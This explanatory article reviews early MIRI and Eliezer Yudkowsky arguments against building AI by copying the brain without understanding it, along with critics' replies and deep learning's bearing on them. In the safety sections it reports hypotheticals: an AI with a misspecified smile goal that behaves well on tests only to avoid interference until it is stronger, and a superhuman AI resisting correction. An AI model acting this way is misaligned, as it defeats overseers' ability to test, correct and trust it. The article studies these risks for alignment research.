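# Early MIRI and Yudkowsky warnings against copying the brain without understanding it

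## What the warnings were about and who made them

Between about 2006 and 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research nonprofit in California, warned against trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) by copying the human brain without understanding it. Nobody could yet explain how intelligence works, and copying the brain seemed to offer a way to build AI without waiting for a theory. They doubted that a machine would think merely because it resembled a brain. They feared that if a machine did think, for reasons its makers could not explain, its makers would have no control over its goals. They also suspected that research aimed at exact copies of human brains would first produce inexact ones. Their warnings belong to the early literature on what researchers now mostly call alignment, the problem of building AI whose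 goals are reliably good for humanity.

### Three routes to a thinking machine

De novo AI is AI that people design from their own theory or methods, without copying a brain. Neuromorphic AI is software that borrows design features from the brain but does not reproduce any particular person's brain. (Engineers also call brain-inspired computer chips neuromorphic, but those are a separate topic.) A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a computer simulation of one scanned brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would.

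A team could build memory, for example, in any of these ways. A de novo team starts from what a memory has to do. It uses a theory, such as probability theory, to work out which stored items are most likely to bear on the present situation, then writes a program to fetch them. No part of the program needs to resemble brain tissue. If the theory is good, the team can explain why each part is there.

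A neuromorphic team starts from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that new memories depend on. Cells in one region of it connect heavily to one another, and many neuroscientists think this wiring lets a fragment of an experience trigger recall of the whole. The team copies the wiring pattern, adds a rule for strengthening connections, feeds the network new data and checks whether it can recall that data. The resulting network doesn't contain any person's memories. The team may know roughly what the circuit does but not know which of its features matter, or how it would behave when connected to twenty other circuits.

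*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, divides brain emulation into scanning the brain in enough detail, translating the scans into a model, and running the model on sufficient hardware. The translation step requires a great deal of knowledge about how neurons and synapses behave, but not a theory of memory or intelligence. If a team scanned a woman's whole brain, including the hippocampus, and the emulation succeeded, the simulation would remember her tenth birthday even if the team couldn't explain how memory works.

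Neuromorphic AI and emulation lie on a continuum, and a failed emulation can in effect be neuromorphic AI created by accident. According to the same summary, an AI that borrows only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a human. An attempted emulation might produce something humanlike but not a copy of any particular person, or something that can do some human tasks but is alien in every other respect.

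The institute's early terminology divided approaches to AI differently. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* accompanied a web tool that turned visitors' probability estimates into a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. It defined neuromorphic AI as a program that models the human brain closely enough to reproduce its general intelligence. Programmers would copy features of human neurobiology and simulate them, without needing to understand in full detail how the program worked. Visitors had to judge how much detail to copy. Success might require simulating every neuron and synapse on a computer a billion times faster than the best supercomputer of the day, or it might require only the machines that the Blue Brain simulation project was already using. Non-neuromorphic AI covered designs guided by a theory of intelligence instead of neurological data. The FAQ acknowledged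 grey areas between the two, but predicted that AI programmers would put their confidence in one approach or the other.

This definition is broader than later usage. It counts a neuron-by-neuron copy as neuromorphic, whereas *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) treats de novo AI, AI based loosely on the brain's principles, and whole brain emulation as separate pathways. The difference matters because one of the institute's warnings was about whether loose copies would arrive before faithful ones, and asking that question requires separate terms for the two.

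Whether a team copies the brain is also separate from whether it understands what it builds. In a 2011 snippet from their *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the institute sorted machines mainly by how well their programmers understand them. A transparent AI is one whose programmers write its code explicitly and largely understand it. An opaque AI might be a messy ensemble of modules, perhaps written by different teams using different languages and approaches. Emulations and hybrids were the third and fourth types. One reader objected that transparency is a sliding scale and that an emulation is just a very opaque system. The objection is fair, and it suggests that sorting AI into three routes can obscure how a de novo AI can also be opaque. If separate teams write the memory, the planner and the language module, they may produce a system whose behavior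 nobody can explain, even though no one copied a brain. A warning against building without understanding applies to that system as much as to one with a copied hippocampus.

### The institute and its texts

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to improve themselves, would then find further improvements, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. He called this the intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an event. Good's idea matters to the argument about brains mainly because a sudden explosion would leave little time to correct a machine with the wrong goals, so its makers would have to get the goals right beforehand. Yudkowsky called a machine that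 met this standard Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent motivations that remain stable while it improves itself. He also used the term for the techniques for building such a machine, and capitalized it to distinguish it from friendliness in the everyday sense.

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the institute and wrote much of its early theory. Salamon worked there with Carl Shulman on whether emulations could be a step toward safe AI. Muehlhauser was executive director when he and Salamon published their chapter on the intelligence explosion in 2012. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

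Yudkowsky described how one might design a benevolent AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). The most relevant texts begin with his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which he circulated as a draft dated 31 August 2006 and Oxford University Press published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. He announced the draft as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and said people should redirect any links from the older work to it. In the draft, he wrote that he had found no major existing works on the subject to cite. The chapter opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI "is that people conclude too early that they understand it".

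In 2007 and 2008 Yudkowsky also wrote the long series of blog posts known as the Sequences. Some of them criticize the habit of arguing from brains to machines by analogy. *Ghosts in the Machine* is about programmers who imagine that a mind is already inside the computer, waiting for instructions. Yudkowsky argued that programmers who don't know how to build decision-making can't rely on the machine's free will to supply it. Late in 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might take off. The institute's 2013 collection of that debate includes posts by Hanson and Shulman on brain emulation.

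The 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* discusses the order in which different kinds of AI might arrive. Muehlhauser posted a draft while the chapter was under peer review for a Springer volume, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, and a preprint was online by the end of March 2012.

### Three claims that can come apart

These texts contain three separate claims about imitating the brain, and evidence for one may not support another.

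The feasibility claim is that resemblance to a brain gives no good reason to expect a machine to be intelligent, and that copying without understanding is the hardest route. For example, if recall depends on the timing of signals, or on some chemistry that the team with the borrowed hippocampal circuit left out, the team has copied the wrong features and, without a theory, has no way to tell. Neuroscience can still be useful under this claim. Yudkowsky and colleagues counted "insights from neuroscience" among the advantages that earlier AI researchers had lacked.

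The safety claim is that if an AI becomes capable without its makers understanding it, they have no reliable way to shape its goals. In this example, the copied circuit works, and so does everything attached to it. The team can test whether the machine remembers, but they can't tell from good recall what it will use its memories for.

The ordering claim is that the knowledge a faithful emulation requires would allow someone to build another kind of AI first. Neuroscientists must learn a good deal about how hippocampal circuits behave before anyone can simulate a particular person's hippocampus, and a team that wants only a better memory module can use that knowledge without completing an emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her work with Shulman, Salamon named hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the main inputs to emulation,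 and pointed out that all three also speed up brain-like AI. She did not know whether they would speed up emulation or brain-like AI more. She told her audience that she was most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation come first.

None of these claims implies another. For example, the feasibility claim could be true and the others false. Borrowed circuits would then almost never produce a mind, but when they did, the makers could train good goals into it, much as people train dogs without knowing canine neurology. Emulation would need little beyond better microscopes and bigger computers, which would give no special help to anyone building a different sort of AI.

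Or suppose that only the safety claim is true. Borrowing from the brain is an excellent shortcut, and scanning improves so quickly that the first emulation runs before anyone has built a brain-like AI. But whoever later builds a capable AI without understanding it still cannot control its goals.

The ordering claim can also be true without the safety claim. Neuroscience might provide an easy route to brain-like AI years before the first emulation, and that AI might readily adopt whatever goals its makers give it. The order of arrival would then be of only historical interest. The ordering claim becomes a warning only when combined with the safety claim or something close to it.

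The institute feared a copy of the brain that was accurate enough to think but not accurate enough to inherit anyone's goals. A faithful emulation might avoid this problem. Its makers would not need to understand how the scanned brain produces its motives, so they could hardly design new ones, but they could choose a person whose motives they already knew and trust the copy to share them. Yudkowsky and colleagues accordingly listed emulation of "individual humans with known motivations" as a possible first step toward safe AI. Salamon likewise thought that emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but she did not regard it as an end point, because emulated researchers could design other AI faster than biological researchers could.

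### Unlikely to work, and dangerous if it does

The feasibility and safety claims can seem to contradict each other. If copying the brain without understanding it will not work, it is unclear why anyone should worry about what goals the resulting system would have.

The two claims are compatible because the feasibility claim concerns how likely such a project is to succeed, while the safety claim concerns what happens if it does. If *p* is the chance that a given project produces a capable AI, and *q* is the chance that this AI has goals harmful to people, then the feasibility claim is that *p* is small. The safety claim, combined with the premise that goals nobody chose will seldom suit humanity, implies that *q* is large. The risk from one project is *p* × *q*, and *p* can be small even when *q* is large.

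The total risk can be large even if *p* is small. For example, with invented values of 1 percent for *p* and 90 percent for *q*, and fifty independent projects, the chance that at least one produces a capable AI with harmful goals is 1 − (1 − 0.009)<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 percent. *p* could also rise. Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 chapter that better hardware reduces how much understanding a builder needs, but does not obviously help make the result Friendly.

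The conditional reading was already in the 2006 draft, so it was not added later to rescue the argument. Yudkowsky described a path to catastrophe in which researchers build AI through an "accretion of working algorithms" without deeply understanding how the combined system works. He asked the reader to imagine that they succeed in making the program intelligent and are wrong only in their vague expectation that it will be friendly. He compared this to natural selection, which produced human beings by keeping chance mutations that happened to work. Since that process produced intelligence without any understanding, he could not have held that success without understanding was impossible. His safety claim also required such success to be possible, because it was about AI built that way.

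This pair of claims does not make the institute right whatever happens. A critic might still complain that it does, because a failed brain-inspired project would support the first claim and a successful one would bring the second into force. But a capable machine that owed its abilities to poorly understood borrowings from the brain would be evidence against the feasibility claim. It would not by itself confirm the safety claim, which would then be tested by whether the builders could get the goals they wanted.

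## Why resemblance to a brain is no reason to expect intelligence

Yudkowsky argued for the feasibility claim mainly in two blog posts from 2008, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* and *Failure By Analogy*. He was responding to a pitch he had often heard, that an AI would be intelligent because it used a highly parallel neural network, just like the human brain. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving more weight to the stronger connections, and passes on a result. Training changes the strengths until the network's outputs improve. Such programs take their name and rough structure from the brain, and Yudkowsky questioned whether that resemblance is any reason to expect intelligence.

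### The abacus and the computer chip

Yudkowsky's main premise is that two things that share one property need not share another. An alchemist can glaze a lump of lead yellow, like gold, but it is still lead. Yudkowsky compared the pitch that a brain-like system will be intelligent to the magical Law of Similarity, according to which people can bring rain by pouring water on the ground.

He also thought the resemblance was slight. He wrote that the units in a network resemble biological neurons "the way that a ball bearing resembles a foot". Earthworms also have neurons, so anyone who argues from neurons to intelligence has to explain why the machine should turn out like a person rather than a worm. Neurons might not even be the important thing about brains. Evolution cannot go back and replace a poor building material, so animals may think with neurons only because evolution had to build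 with cells. The brain's abilities might come instead from the enormous amount of selection that shaped it.

To show what a good reason would look like, Yudkowsky compared an abacus with a computer chip. Both can add. The chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors will carry it out if each works as specified. The beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads on an abacus, but nobody would give that as the reason the circuit adds. The designer could explain the proof to someone who had never heard of an abacus, and the chip would still work if no abacus had ever existed. Yudkowsky added that without understanding addition he probably couldn't even copy an abacus, because he wouldn't know which aspects of the beads were important. Someone in that position might match the color of the beads but get the number on each rod wrong.

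Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to be able to explain how their algorithm will produce intelligence, and what they mean by the word, to a listener who has never seen a brain. He did not expect random bystanders to manage this, but he wrote that no one would succeed in designing AI without being able to. This claim goes further than his point that resemblance to a brain is no reason to expect intelligence, and it became important later.

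The same comparison explains why Yudkowsky thought the makers of a failed imitation would learn so little from it. If a chip designed for addition returns 5 for 2 + 2, an engineer can trace the signals back to the faulty step, because the design specifies what every part should do. If a network is large, parallel and complicated but not intelligent, its makers have no such specification. In his view, their mistake was to expect resemblance to a brain to produce intelligence, and they can't find that mistake by examining the network.

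Yudkowsky allowed that people could expect a network to think if it were "fully as similar to human brains as individual human brains are to each other". This exception covers a faithful whole brain emulation, and it fits his general view of when analogies are safe. Someone who has crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably try another log at the next river. Similarly, two human brains are products of the same process and have nearly the same parts, so what holds for one usually holds for the other. But he warned that a single internal difference can spoil an analogy between complex mechanisms, as when flipping one bit of a program's input changes its entire output.

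### Kurzweil and the feathered flying machines

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had long predicted that reverse engineering the brain would lead to AI. In a comment on the blog post *A Premature Word on AI*, Yudkowsky described asking Kurzweil why he kept talking about brain modeling. He said Kurzweil answered that it avoided the need to understand intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that working without understanding would always be the hardest way. Kurzweil replied that people weren't willing to believe anyone could understand intelligence, whereas brain modeling clearly showed that AI was possible. Yudkowsky granted that this was a conservative assumption in some ways, but complained that Kurzweil was also using it to reassure people that AIs would be benevolent. This is only Yudkowsky's account, and it gives the gist of the conversation, not its exact words. He said he had not seen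 Kurzweil respond to his last point.

If the account is accurate, the two men were partly answering different questions. The human brain proves that a physical object can be intelligent, and Kurzweil could use it to persuade doubters of that without knowing how it works, but this doesn't show that copying the brain is the easiest way to make another one.

Yudkowsky then asked for one case in history, and then a second, in which people had reverse-engineered a system by duplicating its elementary parts without understanding its higher levels of organization. He also asked whether either case was at all important. A commenter on *Failure By Analogy* later pointed to successful simulations of the retina and the auditory cortex. But the commenter also said that scientists understood how the neurons in those areas process information, so these cases don't meet the challenge. Yudkowsky's own example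 was the walking robot. He argued that by the time engineers make any progress on walking, they understand it well enough that they don't copy human nerves, muscles and bones exactly.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is about flight. Many early flying machines had feathers and a beak, he wrote, and they didn't fly. He thought their inventors copied a bird's anatomy because flight seemed so mysterious that they could not imagine solving it. The Wright brothers could explain that a moving wing holds the plane up by pushing air downward. They had looked at birds, but he was fairly confident that birds did not appear in their final calculations.

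The history of flight is more complicated than this. The Wrights controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings, a method they learned from watching birds, and they relied heavily on wind tunnel tests. The Montgolfier brothers built a working hot air balloon while believing that smoke, not heat, made it rise. Critics raised both cases in 2023. The balloon is the stronger counterexample because its inventors succeeded with the wrong theory. But they had more to go on than a bird's appearance, since they had watched fabric rise over a fire and could repeat the experiment with larger pieces.

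### Objections from 2008

Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky that year, thought he was too critical of arguments from similarity. Hanson asked whether the advice amounted to more than preferring better analogies. He argued that what looks like a surface similarity to one person may be a similarity of causal structure to someone who knows the relevant abstractions. Hanson had a stake in this, because Yudkowsky had dismissed Hanson's comparison of AI with earlier economic transitions as superficial. Other commenters argued that things that look alike often have similar causes, so a likeness is some evidence even when it isn't proof.

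A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that one AI design in 10,000 would be intelligent, that every intelligent design is a network of neuron-like units, and that one in ten of the failures is also such a network. Learning that a design is a network then raises its chance of being intelligent from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The resemblance is evidence, as the commenters say, but Yudkowsky is right that nobody should bet on it. Now suppose the design shares a much rarer feature with the brain, one found in every intelligent design but in only one failure in 10,000. The chance rises to about one half. The strength of the evidence depends on how rarely failures have the shared feature, and in 2008 nobody knew which features of the brain were rare in this way.

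Another objection compared the demand to define intelligence without mentioning brains to complaining that biology textbooks never capture "life". Biologists check their descriptions against living things, and a builder of neural networks could likewise check a network against real brains. This is a reasonable account of how a science of the brain might proceed, but it supports patient comparison at many points and doesn't justify confidence in a network because it resembles a brain in one respect.

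Several readers also said that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, since most people who worked with neural networks wanted to solve particular data-processing problems and did not expect a mind to appear. One defended the Blue Brain project, which simulated brain tissue, because it was checking its simulated neurons against live ones as it went. Yudkowsky replied that Artificial Development, a project that had received millions of dollars, still sounded to him like "neurovoodoo", and that such thinking had been popular in the 1980s. Blue Brain's defender accepted this, and Yudkowsky said he had nothing but respect for researchers who modeled biology in order to understand it, or who knew what their training methods were good for. One funded company and a recollection of the 1980s show that the crude argument existed, but not that it was typical of the field in 2008.

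### The test of deep learning

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has since become the standard way to build AI. A large language model is a network that learns mainly by predicting the next word in a text. The training program measures how wrong each prediction was, uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each connection slightly. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error, but they don't write rules for grammar, arithmetic or reasoning.

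By late 2026, systems built this way could hold fluent conversations, finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. In April 2025, Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* described neural networks that could already beat world champions at chess and Go and predict the structure of almost any known protein with high accuracy.

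In 2023, people began to dispute whether this refutes Yudkowsky. Alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, placed him among the experts who had theoretical reasons to think deep learning could not work and were wrong. Pope quoted the passage about ball bearings and earthworms, though he acknowledged that, more precisely, it dismisses an argument from the brain. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, collected further remarks, including some from 2008 in which Yudkowsky called himself "no fan of neurons" and mocked neural networks as an idea that outsiders had been calling revolutionary for three decades without it producing general intelligence. Turner asked readers whether someone who expected neural networks to succeed would have written such things.

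Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had criticized an inference and made no forecast. Someone can believe a conclusion and still think that most people accept it for bad reasons. He had written approvingly of a robot controlled by a network of about twenty neurons, whose builders knew exactly how it worked. He also wrote that traditional symbolic AI, the rival approach, would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, another 2008 post, he answered an enthusiast for networks that nobody understood by calling the lack of understanding bad. He did not deny that the networks worked. One defender also recalled how unimpressive neural networks were at the time, when a leading laboratory could boast of little more than winning a contest to recognize handwritten digits.

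The defenders have the better reading of the two posts about analogy. The airplane in *Failure By Analogy* flies without much resembling a bird, so Yudkowsky cannot have meant that a machine must closely resemble a brain to think. His exception for near-identical brains is about when resemblance justifies expecting intelligence.

But the defense does not cover everything Yudkowsky wrote. He said that no one would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how the algorithm would produce intelligence, and he told Kurzweil that working without understanding would always be the most difficult way. Both are claims about what would succeed, and both were wrong. In *Artificial Addition* (2007), he also imagined a world where nobody understands arithmetic and a misguided expert proposes training neural networks to do sums without anyone knowing how they do them. He meant the proposal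 as an example of evading the problem, but language models now do sums that nobody programmed them to do.

The prediction was about whether people could get intelligence without a theory of it, so it still fails even though the training procedure designs these systems and people do not. The vast amounts of data and computing power they require would show that building without understanding is the harder method only if building from a theory took less, and nobody has produced a comparable system from a theory of intelligence with any amount of resources.

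A network that predicts text is always wrong by some measurable amount, so researchers can change its layout, data or size, see whether the error falls, and keep what helps. Yudkowsky missed this because he pictured a network that either thinks or doesn't, which would indeed give its makers nothing to use in debugging it. Pope lists many things researchers have tried, including evolved network designs, networks that modify themselves, and training rules modeled on biological neurons, and reports that most of them don't work very well. Researchers could discard these by comparing scores, without knowing why other methods scored better.

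### Whether the likeness was deeper than it looked

Pope also thinks that the likeness between brains and modern AI is more than superficial. He argues that both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, and to a lesser extent from reward. The researchers who arrived at this combination were looking for whatever learned language best, and most were not trying to replicate the brain. Pope concludes that few learning processes learn language well, so evolution and engineering produced similar ones.

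Jacob Cannell had made a similar argument in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), when deep learning was much less capable. He contrasted two views of the brain. In the first, which he thought had shaped Yudkowsky's writing, the brain is a collection of specialized mechanisms that evolved separately for tasks such as recognizing faces or choosing mates. In the second, almost everything in the mind is learned from experience, and the genes supply only a rough layout, a system of rewards, some simple circuits and a general learning procedure.

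Cannell's most striking evidence is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That tissue developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though not as well as normal. Cannell also cites blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening for the echoes, and who process these sounds largely in cortex that would otherwise serve vision. If one learning procedure can produce both sight and echolocation, AI builders might not need to work out how each ability operates. They could build a general learner and give it the right data. Cannell concludes that brain-like AI could be surprisingly close.

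A critic replied that damage to particular regions can cause specific and lasting disabilities, such as an inability to recognize faces, which suggests specialized machinery. Cannell answered that destroying a region would destroy its skill whether the skill was built in or learned. The critic's stronger point was that there was no clear evidence that brains use backpropagation, and that networks needed far more examples than people do. The ferret experiments show that cortex is flexible, but they can't show that an artificial network learns in the same way. Still, Cannell identified the property that turned out to matter, general learning from large amounts of data, partly by studying the brain. This is a success for Hanson's kind of analogy, in which someone looks past the spiderweb of connections to the mechanisms the two systems share.

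In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked the opposite question: whether the differences between brains and networks are a reason to think that AI is hard. He answered that they are almost no evidence of this. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and mysterious designs even where a simple and wasteful one would work. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth harder, so evolution favored packing clever mechanisms into a small one. Engineers can build the larger, cruder machine. Kokotajlo argued that the human brain would look just as it does now even if AI required only a simple network ten times its size.

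Kokotajlo also used flight as his example. He and an assistant gathered figures on the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines and found that airplanes arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle, when people still didn't understand many things about how birds fly. Stronger engines made the design problem easier, and by analogy larger networks and longer training might do the same for AI. Kokotajlo accepted that scale would not make every design work, just as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. He called the precedent weak evidence because it is a single case, and wanted someone to check how typical it was.

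Kokotajlo's argument complements Yudkowsky's more than it contradicts it. Yudkowsky uses the example of ball bearings to argue that a loose likeness to the brain is a poor reason to expect success. Kokotajlo argues from the example of engines that the looseness is an equally poor reason to expect failure. On Kokotajlo's account, anyone who argues that AI needs a certain feature of the brain must show that the feature is necessary and that engineers won't soon find a way to supply it.

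Large language models are not copies of brains. The article in Quanta Magazine reports that it takes a network of five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron, and that artificial networks have no ready equivalent of the slow chemical signals that change how whole brain regions behave. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience. Biology did contribute some ideas, such as the simplified scheme that image-recognition networks borrow from studies of the visual cortex in cats. Some research has also found that language models and human brains process sentences in similar ways. But artificial networks have superficially resembled brains since the 1950s, and for most of that time they could do very little, so the resemblance can't explain why they began to succeed when researchers gave them more layers, more data and faster chips.

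Deep learning has thus shown that people can build intelligence without first understanding it, but Yudkowsky's criticism of the original pitch mostly still holds. The narrower warning about neuromorphic AI remains almost untested, because nobody has yet built a comparably capable machine by copying the brain's circuits.

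## Why an AI built without understanding may have the wrong goals

Deep learning has let developers build capable machines without a theory of intelligence. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that developers without such a theory have no reliable way to choose their machines' goals. His argument starts from how engineers predict what their products will do.

### Chips, bridges and alchemy

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether it multiplies numbers. Manufacturers can still sell chips that multiply reliably because, as Yudkowsky explained, chip designers choose designs they understand and so never face the general problem. Likewise, a civil engineer doesn't have to determine whether an arbitrary heap of steel would carry 30-ton trucks. She chooses a bridge that she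 can show will carry them and adds a safety margin, so she needs to know only that it will hold at least 30 tons.

Yudkowsky thought early hopes for neural networks were closer to alchemy than to bridge building. Alchemists could not say how much lead their recipe would turn into how much gold, or why it shouldn't turn gold into lead instead. He feared that researchers who stumbled on intelligence by accumulating working algorithms would have equally vague hopes about its friendliness. The danger was that they would wrongly believe their AI to be friendly and switch it on. He wrote that their ignorance would not be deadly in itself if they were aware of it.

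Rice's theorem gives this argument less support than it may seem to. It rules out any single method that predicts the behavior of every program, but people may still be able to predict a particular program, perhaps by testing it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, relying on its effects on earlier patients. Anyone making the safety claim therefore has to explain why testing would fail for AI when it was good enough for aspirin.

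Yudkowsky also argued that faster hardware might let people build a capable AI before they know how to control it. Faster computers let people search through more designs by brute force, so they need less understanding to build an AI, but he saw no obvious reason why the same computers would help anyone make it friendly.

Some invented numbers show how this could change the order of events. Suppose that researchers' understanding of minds starts at 10 points and grows by 2 points a year. Making an AI friendly takes 50 points on any hardware, and building a capable AI takes 100 points on today's computers. If computers never improved, researchers would reach 50 points in year 20 and 100 points in year 45, so they would know how to make an AI friendly 25 years before they could build one. Suppose instead that better hardware lowers the requirement for building AI by 8 points a year. Researchers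 could then build a capable AI in year 9, with only 28 points of understanding, but they wouldn't know how to make it friendly until 11 years later, in year 20.

Yudkowsky regarded it as acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both. A project that fails at both leaves its makers with a weak program and the chance to try again. He called it unacceptable to succeed at AI but fail at Friendly AI. He assumed that programmers could rewrite a weak AI whether or not it agreed, but that a superhuman one might resist correction and would probably win. Faster hardware makes it easier to succeed at AI while failing at Friendly AI.

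### Passing every test

Yudkowsky explains his distrust of tests with a story about tanks. The US Army supposedly wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified the other 100 photographs correctly. But the Pentagon found that the network did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

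Yudkowsky noted in the chapter that the story might be apocryphal, and Gwern Branwen (2011) titled an essay about it *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The story therefore can't serve as evidence about networks, but it illustrates how a test can mislead. In the story, the researchers sensibly held back half of their photographs for testing, but the test missed the problem because the weather happened to match the presence of tanks in both halves.

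The chapter applies this to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Simple machines would learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as the thing they value. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, if it became powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. While it was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so its behavior would look right. Once it could manufacture smiles directly, it would act differently under the goal it had learned than under the one its makers intended.

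Yudkowsky's blog post *Magical Categories* (2008) explains why training examples alone can't determine which goal a machine learns. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, which allows 2<sup>65,536</sup> different images. The number of ways to sort those images into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to *that* number. With only three pixels, there are 8 possible images and 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, ways to sort them. If a teacher labels five of the images, 8 ways of sorting still agree with every label but differ on the other three images. Which one a program adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways and not others. If its makers don't understand that bias, they can't tell from a perfect score on the labeled images which concept they have taught.

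### Hibbard's objection

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He argued that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. He also said Yudkowsky had made two incompatible assumptions, that the AI was intelligent enough to take over the galaxy and too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Hibbard wrote that even simple networks could learn that distinction. He added that he had improved his proposal in 2004 so that the machine's idea of happiness would keep changing, reinforced by agreement from the people it recognized.

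Yudkowsky replied on a mailing list in June 2006 that the problem affects learning from labeled examples in general, and that Hibbard had not offered an algorithm that avoids it. Even a network the size of the galaxy would have sorted the same photographs by weather, which looks foolish only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. The machine would not inspect its own code and hand it back if it contained a mistake, because "The AI *is* the code." Early on, nobody would correct it for counting microscopic smileys as smiles, because it could not yet make any. Later, when it could, a vast number of smileys would outweigh a few frowning programmers. He thought the 2004 version had the same flaw, with recordings of people agreeing in place of the smiles.

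Hibbard was right that an AI could learn to tell a drawing of a smile from a happy person. Current systems do this easily, and they can explain why someone who asked for happiness would not want the drawing. This weakens the smiley example as a forecast, because a learner that already has a good concept of human happiness might need only a little training to aim at it. But a machine that can tell the two apart may still pursue the wrong one. *Magical Categories* also considers an AI with a flawless concept of a human smile. It would still have a reason to wire people's faces into permanent smiles, because its makers chose the wrong thing to teach it.

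A commenter on that post added that an AI whose goal was to make as many smiles as possible would gain almost nothing from the few it got by pleasing its programmers. Once it understood its situation, its main reason to behave well would be to keep them from interfering until it was stronger. Its goal would then lead it to do well on tests meant to detect that goal.

### Ignorance is not an ingredient

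*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky published on 7 December 2008 during his debate with Hanson, recounts a conversation with an enthusiast for neural networks. The man thought they were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person and can't be what makes the network work. The man then said that intelligence was too difficult to understand, so people would have to build it without understanding it. Yudkowsky replied that even if they could, they would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome.

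The man only then suggested scanning a brain and duplicating it neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky responded about feasibility, using his usual comparison with people who know nothing about flight except that birds do it. When LessWrong reposted the essay in its *Rerunning the Sequences* series, a reader objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. Later events have proved the reader right about capability. But the objection doesn't apply to the remark about outcomes, because a method can outperform the alternatives at a task while nobody knows what else it will do.

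Very little of the safety argument is about brains. The passages on chips and hardware cover any method of building AI, and the tank and smile examples concern learning from labeled data. Toward the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky complains that neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent, and that programs bred by simulated evolution may do things besides their intended task. He dreads a future in which the world has mature, powerful techniques that can produce AI but not Friendly AI, and has to redo three decades of work. In this argument, copying brain circuits is one more opaque method. It needs separate treatment only if copying a brain would also copy human motives.

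### Whether a brain-like AI would inherit human motives

An engineer who borrows the brain's design could reasonably hope that the resulting machine will care about people. Every generally intelligent human so far has had human motives, and most people care about at least some others.

The chapter's reply begins with the variety of possible minds. Yudkowsky asked the reader to picture a map of them, with all of humanity in one tiny circle, and suggested that a person may have more in common with a petunia than two AI designs have with each other. This variety shows that intelligence alone is no reason to expect kindness. The argument is weaker against the engineer, who is aiming near the human circle rather than picking a point on the map at random.

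The biology in the same part of the chapter offers a better reply. A complex adaptation works only if all of its interdependent parts are present. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population has each of them, independently, only one organism in 1,024 has the complete set. Sexual reproduction would keep breaking up such sets unless nearly everyone had all the genes, which is why human beings everywhere share the same basic emotions. Nothing comparable ensures that a partial copy of the brain includes every part of an adaptation. If compassion depends on ten mechanisms and a team has a 90 percent chance of reproducing each one, again using invented numbers, the chance that it gets all ten is about 35 percent. The team would also have less reason to notice a missing part of compassion than of memory, because the machine could still do its job.

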